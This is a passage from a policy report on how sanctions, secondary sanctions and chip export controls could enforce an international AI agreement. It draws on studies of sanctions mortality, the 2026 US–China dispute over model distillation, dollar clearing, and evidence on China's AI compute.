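- An instrumental variable is something that affects whether a country is sanctioned but should not otherwise affect its health. They used votes in the UN General Assembly, because the US and EU are less likely to sanction countries that vote as they do.

Sanctions raised mortality by about 9% among children under five and 2.4% among people aged 60 to 80. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions (those the US or EU imposed without a UN programme against the same target) caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 368,000 to 761,000, and even the low end is more than three times the average annual number of battle deaths in that period.

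Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect for UN sanctions, and American sanctions seemed to account for most of the harm. Possible reasons are that the UN takes more care to spare civilians and that the dollar gives American sanctions a wider reach. But the researchers warn that their data can't rule out a substantial effect from UN sanctions. An earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues associated UN sanctions with a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy, according to the letter *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*.

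The main objection to the causal claim is that a crisis can bring both sanctions and deaths. If a government seizes power and wrecks the health service in the same year, other countries may impose sanctions just as mortality starts to rise. Death rates would then be steady before the sanctions and higher afterwards, even if the sanctions had no effect. The event study and the Granger tests can't detect this. The voting method might, but governments that vote against the United States at the UN may also run their countries badly. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and report that most of their results held after they adjusted for trade and economic policy.

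The death toll is less certain than the direction of the effect. The main model includes only whether a country was under a given type of sanctions, so it applies the same average effect to mild and severe cases. Its estimate of 564,258 deaths a year equals 3.6% of deaths in sanctioned countries, which implies nearly 16 million deaths a year in those countries, roughly a quarter of the world total. Many of those 16 million people must have lived under fairly light sanctions. An appendix tests measures of severity, but the main estimate doesn't use them.

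The evidence from individual countries is less clear. The letter on life expectancy finds no clear break in Iran's figures when sanctions changed, though its title suggests that life expectancy reacts late. Economists disagree about whether sanctions helped or hurt Venezuela. Santos and colleagues argue that sanctions raised welfare by restraining an authoritarian government, while Rodríguez (2026) replies that the economy shrank faster after they began. The mortality study discloses that Rodríguez directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in litigation involving the country.

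Better evidence is scarce. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) identified 31 core studies, only one of which used quasi-experimental methods. It is reasonable to believe that broad economic sanctions cause deaths, but the evidence is too weak to rely on any particular death toll.

The harm to civilians is a strong argument against answering ordinary breaches of an AI agreement with a general embargo. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that children under five, who have no influence over a government's computing projects, account for about half of the deaths from sanctions since 1970. A government convinced that a breach threatened everyone's survival might accept such deaths, but it would need a good reason to think the embargo would stop the breach in time.

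### Whom an AI agreement could name

The US has two main ways to penalize a named foreign firm. The Commerce Department can put it on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods or technology. The Treasury can block its property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Members of an AI agreement could use similar measures against the people and firms involved in a forbidden training run.

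| Who | What they could lose | How they might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Chips, rented computing power, foreign investors and customers | Move staff and models to a new company, or live on state money |
| Data centre operator | Replacement chips, software support, foreign tenants | Keep running the chips it has |
| Chip buyer or reseller | Suppliers and bank accounts | Buy through a new shell company |
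| Officials | Property abroad and visas | Keep their wealth at home |
| Researchers | Travel, foreign jobs and joint projects | Accept higher pay from the state |

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes using such penalties in stages against Chinese companies accused of copying American models. The US would first put the laboratories on the Entity List. It would then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and freeze the assets of executives, researchers and the brokers who supplied fake accounts. It would block all the laboratories' property only if they persisted. At each stage, the US would state what the laboratories had to do to get relief.

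Listed firms can avoid restrictions by setting up new companies. Just Security cites findings that listed Chinese firms have created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A US rule that automatically covered companies at least half owned by listed firms would have closed part of this loophole, but the US government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

Researchers are a questionable target for sanctions. An engineer may not know that a training run is illegal, and one who does know could be the inspectors' best witness. A visa ban would make it harder for that person to leave the country and talk to inspectors. Governments would do better to sanction the officials and executives who approved the run, and to promise researchers protection if they come forward.

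The evidence behind targeted sanctions must also stand up in court. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled an asset freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because the EU had not told him the evidence against him. Governments that learned of a hidden data centre through secret intelligence could face the same problem.

### Would a state project notice?

Most of the losses from targeted sanctions would affect a private laboratory, because it needs customers and investors. A state project may be less affected, since it can pay its staff and electricity bills in the country's own currency and its leaders may not want to travel. In March 2007 the Security Council added the Iranian scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh to its asset-freeze list. He remained a leading figure in Iran's military research until his assassination in November 2020.

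Losing access to chips would affect the project. The most useful companies to sanction may be the foreign resellers and data centre operators that supply it, since they usually have other customers to lose. In November 2026 the US added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. It cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips but did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Even a penalty on one company can be slow. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed "for months" but that the decision belonged to Commerce, in remarks quoted by Rupar (2026).

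### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In July 2026 the US threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies by name. The companies had not breached any AI agreement, because none restricted what they were accused of doing. The dispute was about distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but the US complained that Chinese laboratories had used fraud to do it on a huge scale. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

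To avoid friction with Beijing, the US had already delayed adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, even though an official panel had approved them for it (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). Then, on 16 July, Moonshot released a powerful model called Kimi K3. Five days later, Bessent said of Chinese AI companies that "we have the ability to sanction them" (Semafor, *US could sanction top Chinese AI models*, 2026). The next day, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using an Anthropic model and Nvidia chips to create K3 (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026).

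China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures, according to Reuters' *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying* (2026). The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes. The threat was credible because a month earlier China had stopped exports of goods with military uses to ten American firms, including two rare earth companies, after the US barred some Chinese technology companies from defence contracts, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

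As far as public reporting shows, the US had not sanctioned any Chinese laboratory for distillation by early December. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported no such listing by mid-October. A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to act and Congress to pass a bill against model theft, which a House committee had approved by late July. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported critics' objections that the bill relied too heavily on companies' terms of service and would let the government name offenders without enough independent evidence.

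The US did sanction five Chinese entities on 19 October, but the reason was the theft of trade secrets from Google. They included a start-up founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in his company (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). China again promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. It also objected to a US order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

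The threat of sanctions did not end distillation. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that ending distillation would slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them, because they also do their own serious research.

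Practical obstacles seem to have mattered more than blacklisting. Z.AI (Zhipu) has been on the Entity List since January 2025 but released another model in November 2026. Its next flagship was late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A new American rule on overseas data centres threatened to delay it further. Moonshot, which the US had threatened but not sanctioned, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power.

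## Secondary sanctions and the reach of the dollar

The Entity List stops American suppliers from dealing with a company like Megaspeed. The United States uses secondary sanctions to reach suppliers and banks in third countries, usually by threatening to cut them off from the American financial system. Most large banks comply, even where American law does not bind them, because they cannot make dollar payments around the world without accounts at American banks.

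### How a dollar payment crosses borders

Suppose a Turkish manufacturer buys $1 million of machinery from a Malaysian company, and the contract is in dollars. Neither company is American and the machinery never goes near the United States, but the payment does:

1. The manufacturer asks its bank in Istanbul to pay, and the bank takes the money from the manufacturer's account.
2. The Istanbul bank sends an instruction, usually through SWIFT, to a bank in New York where it keeps a dollar account. Bankers call this a correspondent account.
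3. The New York bank checks the names in the instruction against the US Treasury's sanctions list. If it finds no match, it takes $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account.
4. It passes the money to a second New York bank, where the Malaysian company's bank keeps its dollars. It does this through Fedwire, which the US central bank runs, or through a private network called CHIPS.
5. The second New York bank adds $1 million to the Malaysian bank's account, and the Malaysian bank credits its customer.

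This process is called dollar clearing. A foreign bank that held both companies' accounts could move the money on its own books, but it would still need a New York account to pay anyone else.

The third step gives the US its power over ordinary sanctions, because American law binds the New York bank. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the French bank moved more than $8.8 billion through the US between 2004 and 2012 for Sudanese, Cuban and Iranian customers under sanctions. It got around the check by deleting their names from payment messages and routing money through other banks. In 2014 it agreed to pay $8.97 billion, and it had to suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines at fault.

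BNP broke American law because its payments passed through the US, but secondary sanctions also cover payments made entirely outside the country. Kenyon explains in *Secondary Sanctions* that the US cannot tell a foreign bank what to do at home in its own currency, but it can forbid Americans to deal with that bank. If the Istanbul bank financed a shipment to Russia in lira, the US could order the New York bank to close its account. The Istanbul bank could then no longer send dollars for any of its customers, and other foreign banks might avoid it to protect their own accounts.

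Whether a bank gives in to the threat of secondary sanctions should depend on how much it earns from dollar business compared with trade with the target. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from the target and $100 million from business that needs dollar accounts. It should drop the target if it thinks the chance of losing those accounts is above 2%. A small bank that earns the same $2 million from the target but only $1 million from dollar business should keep the target even if it is certain to lose its dollar accounts.

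### Networks with a few hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why much of the world's money passes through a few places. A bank that needs a messaging service will choose the one most other banks already use, which makes that service more attractive to other banks. SWIFT served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Other networks grow in the same way, until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Businesses built these networks for efficiency, but governments can also use them to coerce others.

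A government with authority over a hub can use it to watch others or to shut them out. Farrell and Newman call the first use the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get payment records from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The second use is the "chokepoint effect", as when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

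A government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub, and sometimes it needs a partner. SWIFT is based in Belgium, and Farrell and Newman doubt that the US or the EU acting alone could easily have forced it to cut off Iranian banks in 2012. In 2018, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks again under the threat of American sanctions and against the EU's wishes, though it said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. By then, the American threat evidently mattered more than SWIFT's location in the EU.

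Farrell and Newman do not expect hubs to control markets where many suppliers can sell a commodity without a shared network, which limits how well their theory applies to sanctions on goods. An oil seller can find a buyer without SWIFT if the two can agree on another way to pay.

### European companies and Iran

When the US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European governments tried to protect their companies from the sanctions that followed. The EU already had a blocking statute, written in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and it added the new Iran sanctions to the statute's annex. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed sanctions, makes foreign judgments based on them unenforceable in the EU, and lets companies claim compensation for their losses. European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the dollar,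 according to *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025).

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain also set up INSTEX, a company meant to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed its first transaction in March 2020, handled only a few more and closed in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*. Avoiding the dollar did not protect exporters, because the US could still punish them for trading with Iran in any currency.

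The threat of sanctions can also make companies abandon a project already under way. In December 2019 Congress required sanctions on foreigners who supplied ships to lay the Nord Stream 2 pipeline. Allseas, the Swiss-based company that was laying it, stopped work almost immediately. Russia had to finish the pipeline with its own ships, which took until September 2021. In November 2023 the US sanctioned Arctic LNG 2, a Russian gas terminal, and the main foreign partners suspended their participation within eight weeks. The terminal has exported far less than it could, although Chinese buyers were taking cargoes by late summer 2025. In both cases the threat caused a long delay but did not stop the project.

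### The December 2023 order

The largest recent test of secondary sanctions concerns Russia's war industry. On 22 December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to sanction foreign banks that carried out significant transactions for that industry. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the order applied whether or not a bank knew it was handling such transactions, so a bank could not avoid sanctions by choosing not to investigate.

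Chinese banks reacted strongly, even though most of the payments were in yuan and did not pass through New York. Many of them, including the large state bank ICBC, stopped accepting yuan from Russian firms in spring 2024, according to media reports cited by BOFIT (2024). By mid-2024, Chinese banks were returning about 80% of Russian yuan payments, according to a Russian state-controlled outlet quoted by The Kyiv Independent.

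Trade fell much less than that figure suggests. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that China's exports to Russia were nearly 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, and down again in April. But OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024) found that they soon returned to the previous year's level and were 10% above it by August. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about 20% in the first seven months of 2024. Russia's total imports were down 8% after eight months.

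Russian importers instead paid through new subsidiaries abroad, through intermediaries with no visible link to Russia, or with cash, gold and cryptocurrency. Small Chinese banks near the border, which had little international business to lose, took over some of the large banks' work but lacked the staff to handle all of it. Payments became slower and more expensive. Even payments for unsanctioned goods, such as clothing, ran into difficulties because many banks preferred to refuse anything Russian.

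Hilgenstock rates the order among the most effective measures against Russia and points out that for almost two years the threat alone was enough. CSIS is more skeptical. It finds that Turkish exports of sensitive goods were already falling in 2023, that flows through India and other countries rose as Turkey's declined, and that the timing of these shifts only loosely matches particular sanctions. This evidence suggests that the order changed how banks behaved, but that traders opened a new route whenever it closed one. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because the US was acting with a large coalition and no law in the countries concerned required their banks to defy the order.

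### Chinese refineries and Iranian oil

The limits are clearest in the oil trade between Iran and China. China's three big state oil companies have extensive dealings with Western banks and avoid Iranian crude, according to 信報財經新聞's *美國難阻中國「茶壺」煉油廠購買伊朗石油* (2026), a Hong Kong summary of reporting by the New York Times. The buyers are small independent refineries, known as "teapots", that sell their fuel inside China. Many have almost no foreign business, and observers believe they pay mostly in yuan or cryptocurrency. USCC's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, adds that China knowingly misreports the oil's origin in its customs data.

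The US sanctioned four of these refineries in 2025 and a much larger one, owned by Hengli Petrochemical, in April 2026. As a result, the refineries had trouble securing crude and had to sell their products under other names, L'Orient Today reported. But they kept importing Iranian oil during 2026, according to a US Treasury alert described in NDTV's *China Invokes First-ever "Blocking Order" Against US Sanctions*. The late-April alert put China's share of Iran's petroleum exports at about 90%, as reported in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*.

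On 2 May China's commerce ministry prohibited compliance with the sanctions on the five refineries. This was the first use of blocking rules that China had adopted in 2021, and it left banks, insurers and traders subject to conflicting laws, according to Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026). Companies may apply for an exemption from the order if obeying it would cause them exceptional hardship, Fortune (2026) reported. Exemptions may be a way to spare the biggest state banks a choice between obeying Beijing and keeping access to dollars. Still, a Chinese order is harder to ignore than the EU's statute, because the state owns the country's largest banks.

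Those banks would be the obvious target for an American government determined to stop the trade, but they also handle payments between American companies and Chinese factories. If the US cut them off, supply chains for electronics and medicines could seize up and American prices would soar, according to Deccan Herald. A round of Iran sanctions in August 2026 covered dozens of companies in mainland China and Hong Kong but no major Chinese bank.

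The US has continued to target smaller intermediaries. On 23 November it sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key personnel, and warned that anyone who helped Iran evade sanctions could lose access to the American financial system (Xinhua, *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran*, 2026). The same day, a Treasury agency identified nearly $15 billion of transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 as potentially linked to Iran's hidden banking networks (Shalal, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*, 2026). American officials can evidently trace much of this money, but usually only after it has moved.

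### Does using this power wear it out?

Kilcrease argues that the number of American campaigns has pushed other countries to build systems that don't rely on the US, which will weaken later campaigns. Custer (2024), in *U.S. Sanctions and the Global South*, counts eight main anti-sanctions laws in China. China also has its own network for cross-border payments in yuan, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS). CSIS reports that CIPS now processes more than $100 billion a day and that such alternatives are much better developed than they were when INSTEX began. CSIS takes no position on whether countries will abandon the dollar, but warns that overuse of sanctions could "consume U.S. leverage".

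Farrell and Newman expect slower change, with established hubs resisting disruption in the short to medium term, though not forever. They argue that a rival has to be better and also persuade many users to move at about the same time, since people have little reason to join a network that few others use.

Russia's experience supports their view up to a point. By June 2024 more than four-fifths of its payments for imports were in roubles and yuan, according to OSW, so it had largely stopped using the dollar for imports. Chinese banks still sent back its yuan payments. A payment in yuan doesn't go through banks in New York, but the bank that handles it usually has other customers who need dollars, and the US can threaten that business.

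The two sides may be arguing about different things, because the dollar can remain dominant in world trade while sanctions become easier to evade. To evade them, a target needs only a few banks that have no dollar business. China has had one since 2012, when the US cut off the Bank of Kunlun for serving Iranian banks. After that, the bank had little more to lose by handling trade with Iran. Such channels have so far been slow, and small banks can't handle the trade of a large economy, but they could easily handle the payments for one data centre.

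Stablecoins offer another route. They are digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually dollars, and one company can send them to another without a correspondent account. But many issuers can freeze tokens, and an issuer that keeps its reserves in American banks or bonds is exposed to American pressure.

### A forbidden cluster in a mid-sized state

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized country with an open economy hosts a data centre of 50,000 H100s. The parties to an AI agreement establish that the operator has been training models above the cap, and the host government refuses to close the site. The US then threatens secondary sanctions against any foreign bank or company that does significant business with the operator. No government has used secondary sanctions against a data centre like this, so the timings in the table are rough guesses, based on how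 quickly Allseas, the partners in Arctic LNG 2 and the Chinese banks reacted.

| Supplier | When it would probably withdraw | What the site would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and large distributors | Within days | New and replacement chips |
| Small chip resellers | Perhaps never | Little, if they can still find stock |
| Foreign cloud companies | Within days | Computing power rented abroad, and tenants at the site |
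| Makers of power and cooling equipment | Within weeks | Spare parts, visiting engineers and equipment for extensions |
| Insurers | Within weeks, or at the next renewal | Cover for the building and hardware, which lenders often require |
| International banks | Days for payments, weeks for loans | Dollar payments and any credit not yet drawn |
| The host country's own banks | One to three months | The operator's everyday accounts |

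The chips would keep running despite these withdrawals. At the speeds assumed earlier, the site would need about 14 hours to train a model at the 10^24 FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, so it could train roughly a hundred such models in two months. Local currency would cover the running costs, and the state could insure the building, as Asian governments did for tankers carrying Iranian oil. The loss of replacement parts would eventually slow the site, but probably over years.

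The threat to the host's banks might work sooner, because it gives the host government a reason to close the site. A mid-sized economy usually needs dollars to import fuel and food and to repay foreign debts. If its leading banks expected to lose their New York accounts over one data centre, they would press the government hard. The government would very likely close the site if it only wanted the rent from a foreign AI company, but it might not if it expected the cluster to transform its security.

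The same threat could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Foreign banks might refuse all payments from the country, as some did with Russia, and importers of medicine would suffer along with the operator. The US could reduce that risk by naming only the operator and its bank at first, and publishing licences for food and medical trade at the same time. Even so, some foreign banks would probably avoid the whole country.

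Secondary sanctions would be much more useful while the site was still under construction. The builder would then need loans, insurance, transformers, cooling equipment and tens of thousands of chips, and losing any one of them could delay the project. If the delay were as long as Nord Stream 2's after Allseas left, inspectors and diplomats would have well over a year to act. But a lawful data centre under construction looks the same, so the agreement would have to make building any large unmonitored site a breach.

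The effectiveness of secondary sanctions would also depend heavily on China. If it protected the host, Chinese banks without dollar business could handle the payments, and Beijing could order Chinese suppliers to ignore the American threat. If China were a party to the agreement, it could promise not to use its blocking rules against sanctions the agreement called for. The EU could easily make a similar promise, since its blocking statute covers only the American measures listed in the annex.

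### When Washington is the violator or stays outside

Secondary sanctions based on the dollar depend on the US government. If the US itself broke the limit, no other state could cut American banks off from the dollar. If the US stayed outside the agreement, the parties could not use the dollar against a violator, and Washington might even reassure banks that continued to serve the violator. Even if the US joined, a president could decline to issue the threat or trade it away, as the diesel deal with Russia showed.

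The sanctions on Russia's shadow fleet give some idea of what other countries can do without American help. By late October 2025 the EU had listed 526 tankers, Britain 519 and the US only 215. The lists overlap only partly, so researchers could compare their effects, and Hilgenstock reports that American listings had the stronger impact. A port or refinery that handled a tanker on the American list risked losing access to the dollar, while the EU and British lists carried no comparable threat.

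The EU has begun to build such a threat. Since June 2023 it has been able to ban exports of certain goods to foreign companies that help Russia evade sanctions, and since July 2025 it can also bar Europeans from dealing with foreign banks that do so. Hilgenstock argues that the size of the European market gives these measures real potential, but every member state must agree to each listing. The EU also gained the power to target foreign banks more than three years after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Parties that wanted to enforce an AI limit without the US would need to have such laws ready before a breach.

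## Export controls that deny AI chips

An export control that keeps AI chips out of a country slows AI projects there even if the government never changes its mind, whereas secondary sanctions work through fear of penalties. Export controls are therefore the obvious option against a state that values AI too highly to bargain over it.

The only large test of sanctions on AI itself is the American effort since 2019 to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. These measures do not enforce an agreement, since China had not agreed to limit its AI and the US has not offered to lift the controls in return for such limits. They are therefore evidence of how far export controls can constrain a large, capable country, but not of whether they would deter or reverse a violation of an agreement.

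### The controls from 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the US put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, citing violations of sanctions on Iran. Kilcrease explains that American firms soon realised they could legally keep supplying Huawei from their factories abroad. In 2020 the US closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which it later also used against Russia.

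Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a processor that Huawei designed. No American company is involved in the sale, but the factory uses American machines, and Huawei's engineers used American design software. Under the US foreign direct product rule, the processor counts as a direct product of US technology, so the factory needs an American licence to deliver it. Kilcrease notes that a modern chip factory can hardly run without some American tool or program. The rule can therefore apply to almost any advanced chip.

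In December 2020 the US also listed SMIC, China's most important chip manufacturer. By then American officials had persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the light in older machines, so it can draw finer patterns in a single pass.

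Earlier measures covered particular companies and one type of machine, but in October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to every buyer in China, civilian or military. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan later added their own controls on chipmaking tools. The 2022 rules nearly shut down Taiwanese and South Korean factories in China before the US exempted them.

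Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just within the limits. The H800 was an H100 with slower links to other chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. The US banned the H800 in October 2023. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, tightened the controls again and extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data. A month later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system that capped how many AI chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

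The US then loosened its policy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but in July it agreed to let them resume. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of essential materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In January 2026 the US went further and agreed to consider licences case by case for chips like the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. It had previously refused almost all such licences. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of any such chip to China at half the number sold in the US, and requires an American laboratory to test samples before export.

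The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely, in data centres outside China. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully train a model in Malaysia on chips that suppliers could not lawfully ship to China. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the US now also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,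 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In about 38 days, that many could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues proposed. The US chose its threshold to hinder frontier training, and would need a much lower one to enforce a cap like that.

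### How much computing power China has

In 2025 the US had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI. For the same group's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to judge which chips the buildings held.

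Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the Horinger site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The paper projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

This comparison covers only two sites, not the two countries as a whole, and American companies may have more money to spend. But a lack of buildings or electricity can't explain much of the difference. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the US, a far smaller gap than the one in AI chips.

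Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. In the full report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million much faster ones. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei can't meet demand at home and has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

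The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. In its model, the stockpile runs out this year, about two years after the US restricted HBM. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China also lacks a working EUV machine. Press reports describe a prototype former ASML employees helped to build. Kilcrease calls 2030 an optimistic date for its first working chips, and thinks replacing ASML's machines would take China more than a decade in all. Until then, SMIC has to draw fine patterns by exposing the silicon several times with older machines. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

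### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If most were comparable to H100s, the median would exceed Horinger's entire capacity. According to an analyst whom Kilcrease cites, one illegal shipment is often worth more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget. Smuggled chips are expensive, though. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market, Downing reported in November (*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026).

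Some of the leakage involved the largest suppliers. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, according to Epoch AI. TSMC denies reports that it violated the controls. Kilcrease points out that the US could hardly punish TSMC severely, because American companies depend on its factories too.

Renting chips abroad matters more than smuggling them. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies had remote access in 2026 to overseas chips equivalent to about a million H100s. That is more than Huawei will make all year. The article also gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, made before the November rule. According to Downing, Nvidia was restricting these rentals before the rule, with a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers at its overseas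 partners.

All this helps explain why the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier", citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. Chinese laboratories also narrow the gap by distilling American models and using published research. Scarce hardware still slows them down. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed one of its models, and Moonshot's fear of losing its overseas computing power, mentioned earlier, suggests that it relies heavily on rented chips.

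### Did the controls work?

Kilcrease rates the chip controls a success because China has not been able to reproduce the technology it can't buy, which is a narrow, short-term standard. But she doubts the success will last, because enforcement is weak and the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own technology.

Both defenders and critics rely on a claim about what would have happened without the controls. Defenders say China would have advanced faster. Chinese companies have made impressive breakthroughs, such as a 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023 and DeepSeek's models, but these would probably have come sooner with free access to Western technology. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if the US exported three million H200s to China in 2026, it would supply more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those exports would also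 be more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026, measured in H100 equivalents.

Critics say that without the controls China would have stayed dependent on American technology, because private Chinese firms preferred Nvidia's better chips. They argue that the controls gave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers the customers, revenue and experience they needed to improve. On this view, the US gained a temporary lead but lost the ability to threaten China with a chip cutoff, which it might need later.

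There is some evidence of such a shift. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion Chinese data centre plan that would rely mostly on domestic chips. Another Chinese chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, reports that its newest chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026). *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China) examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

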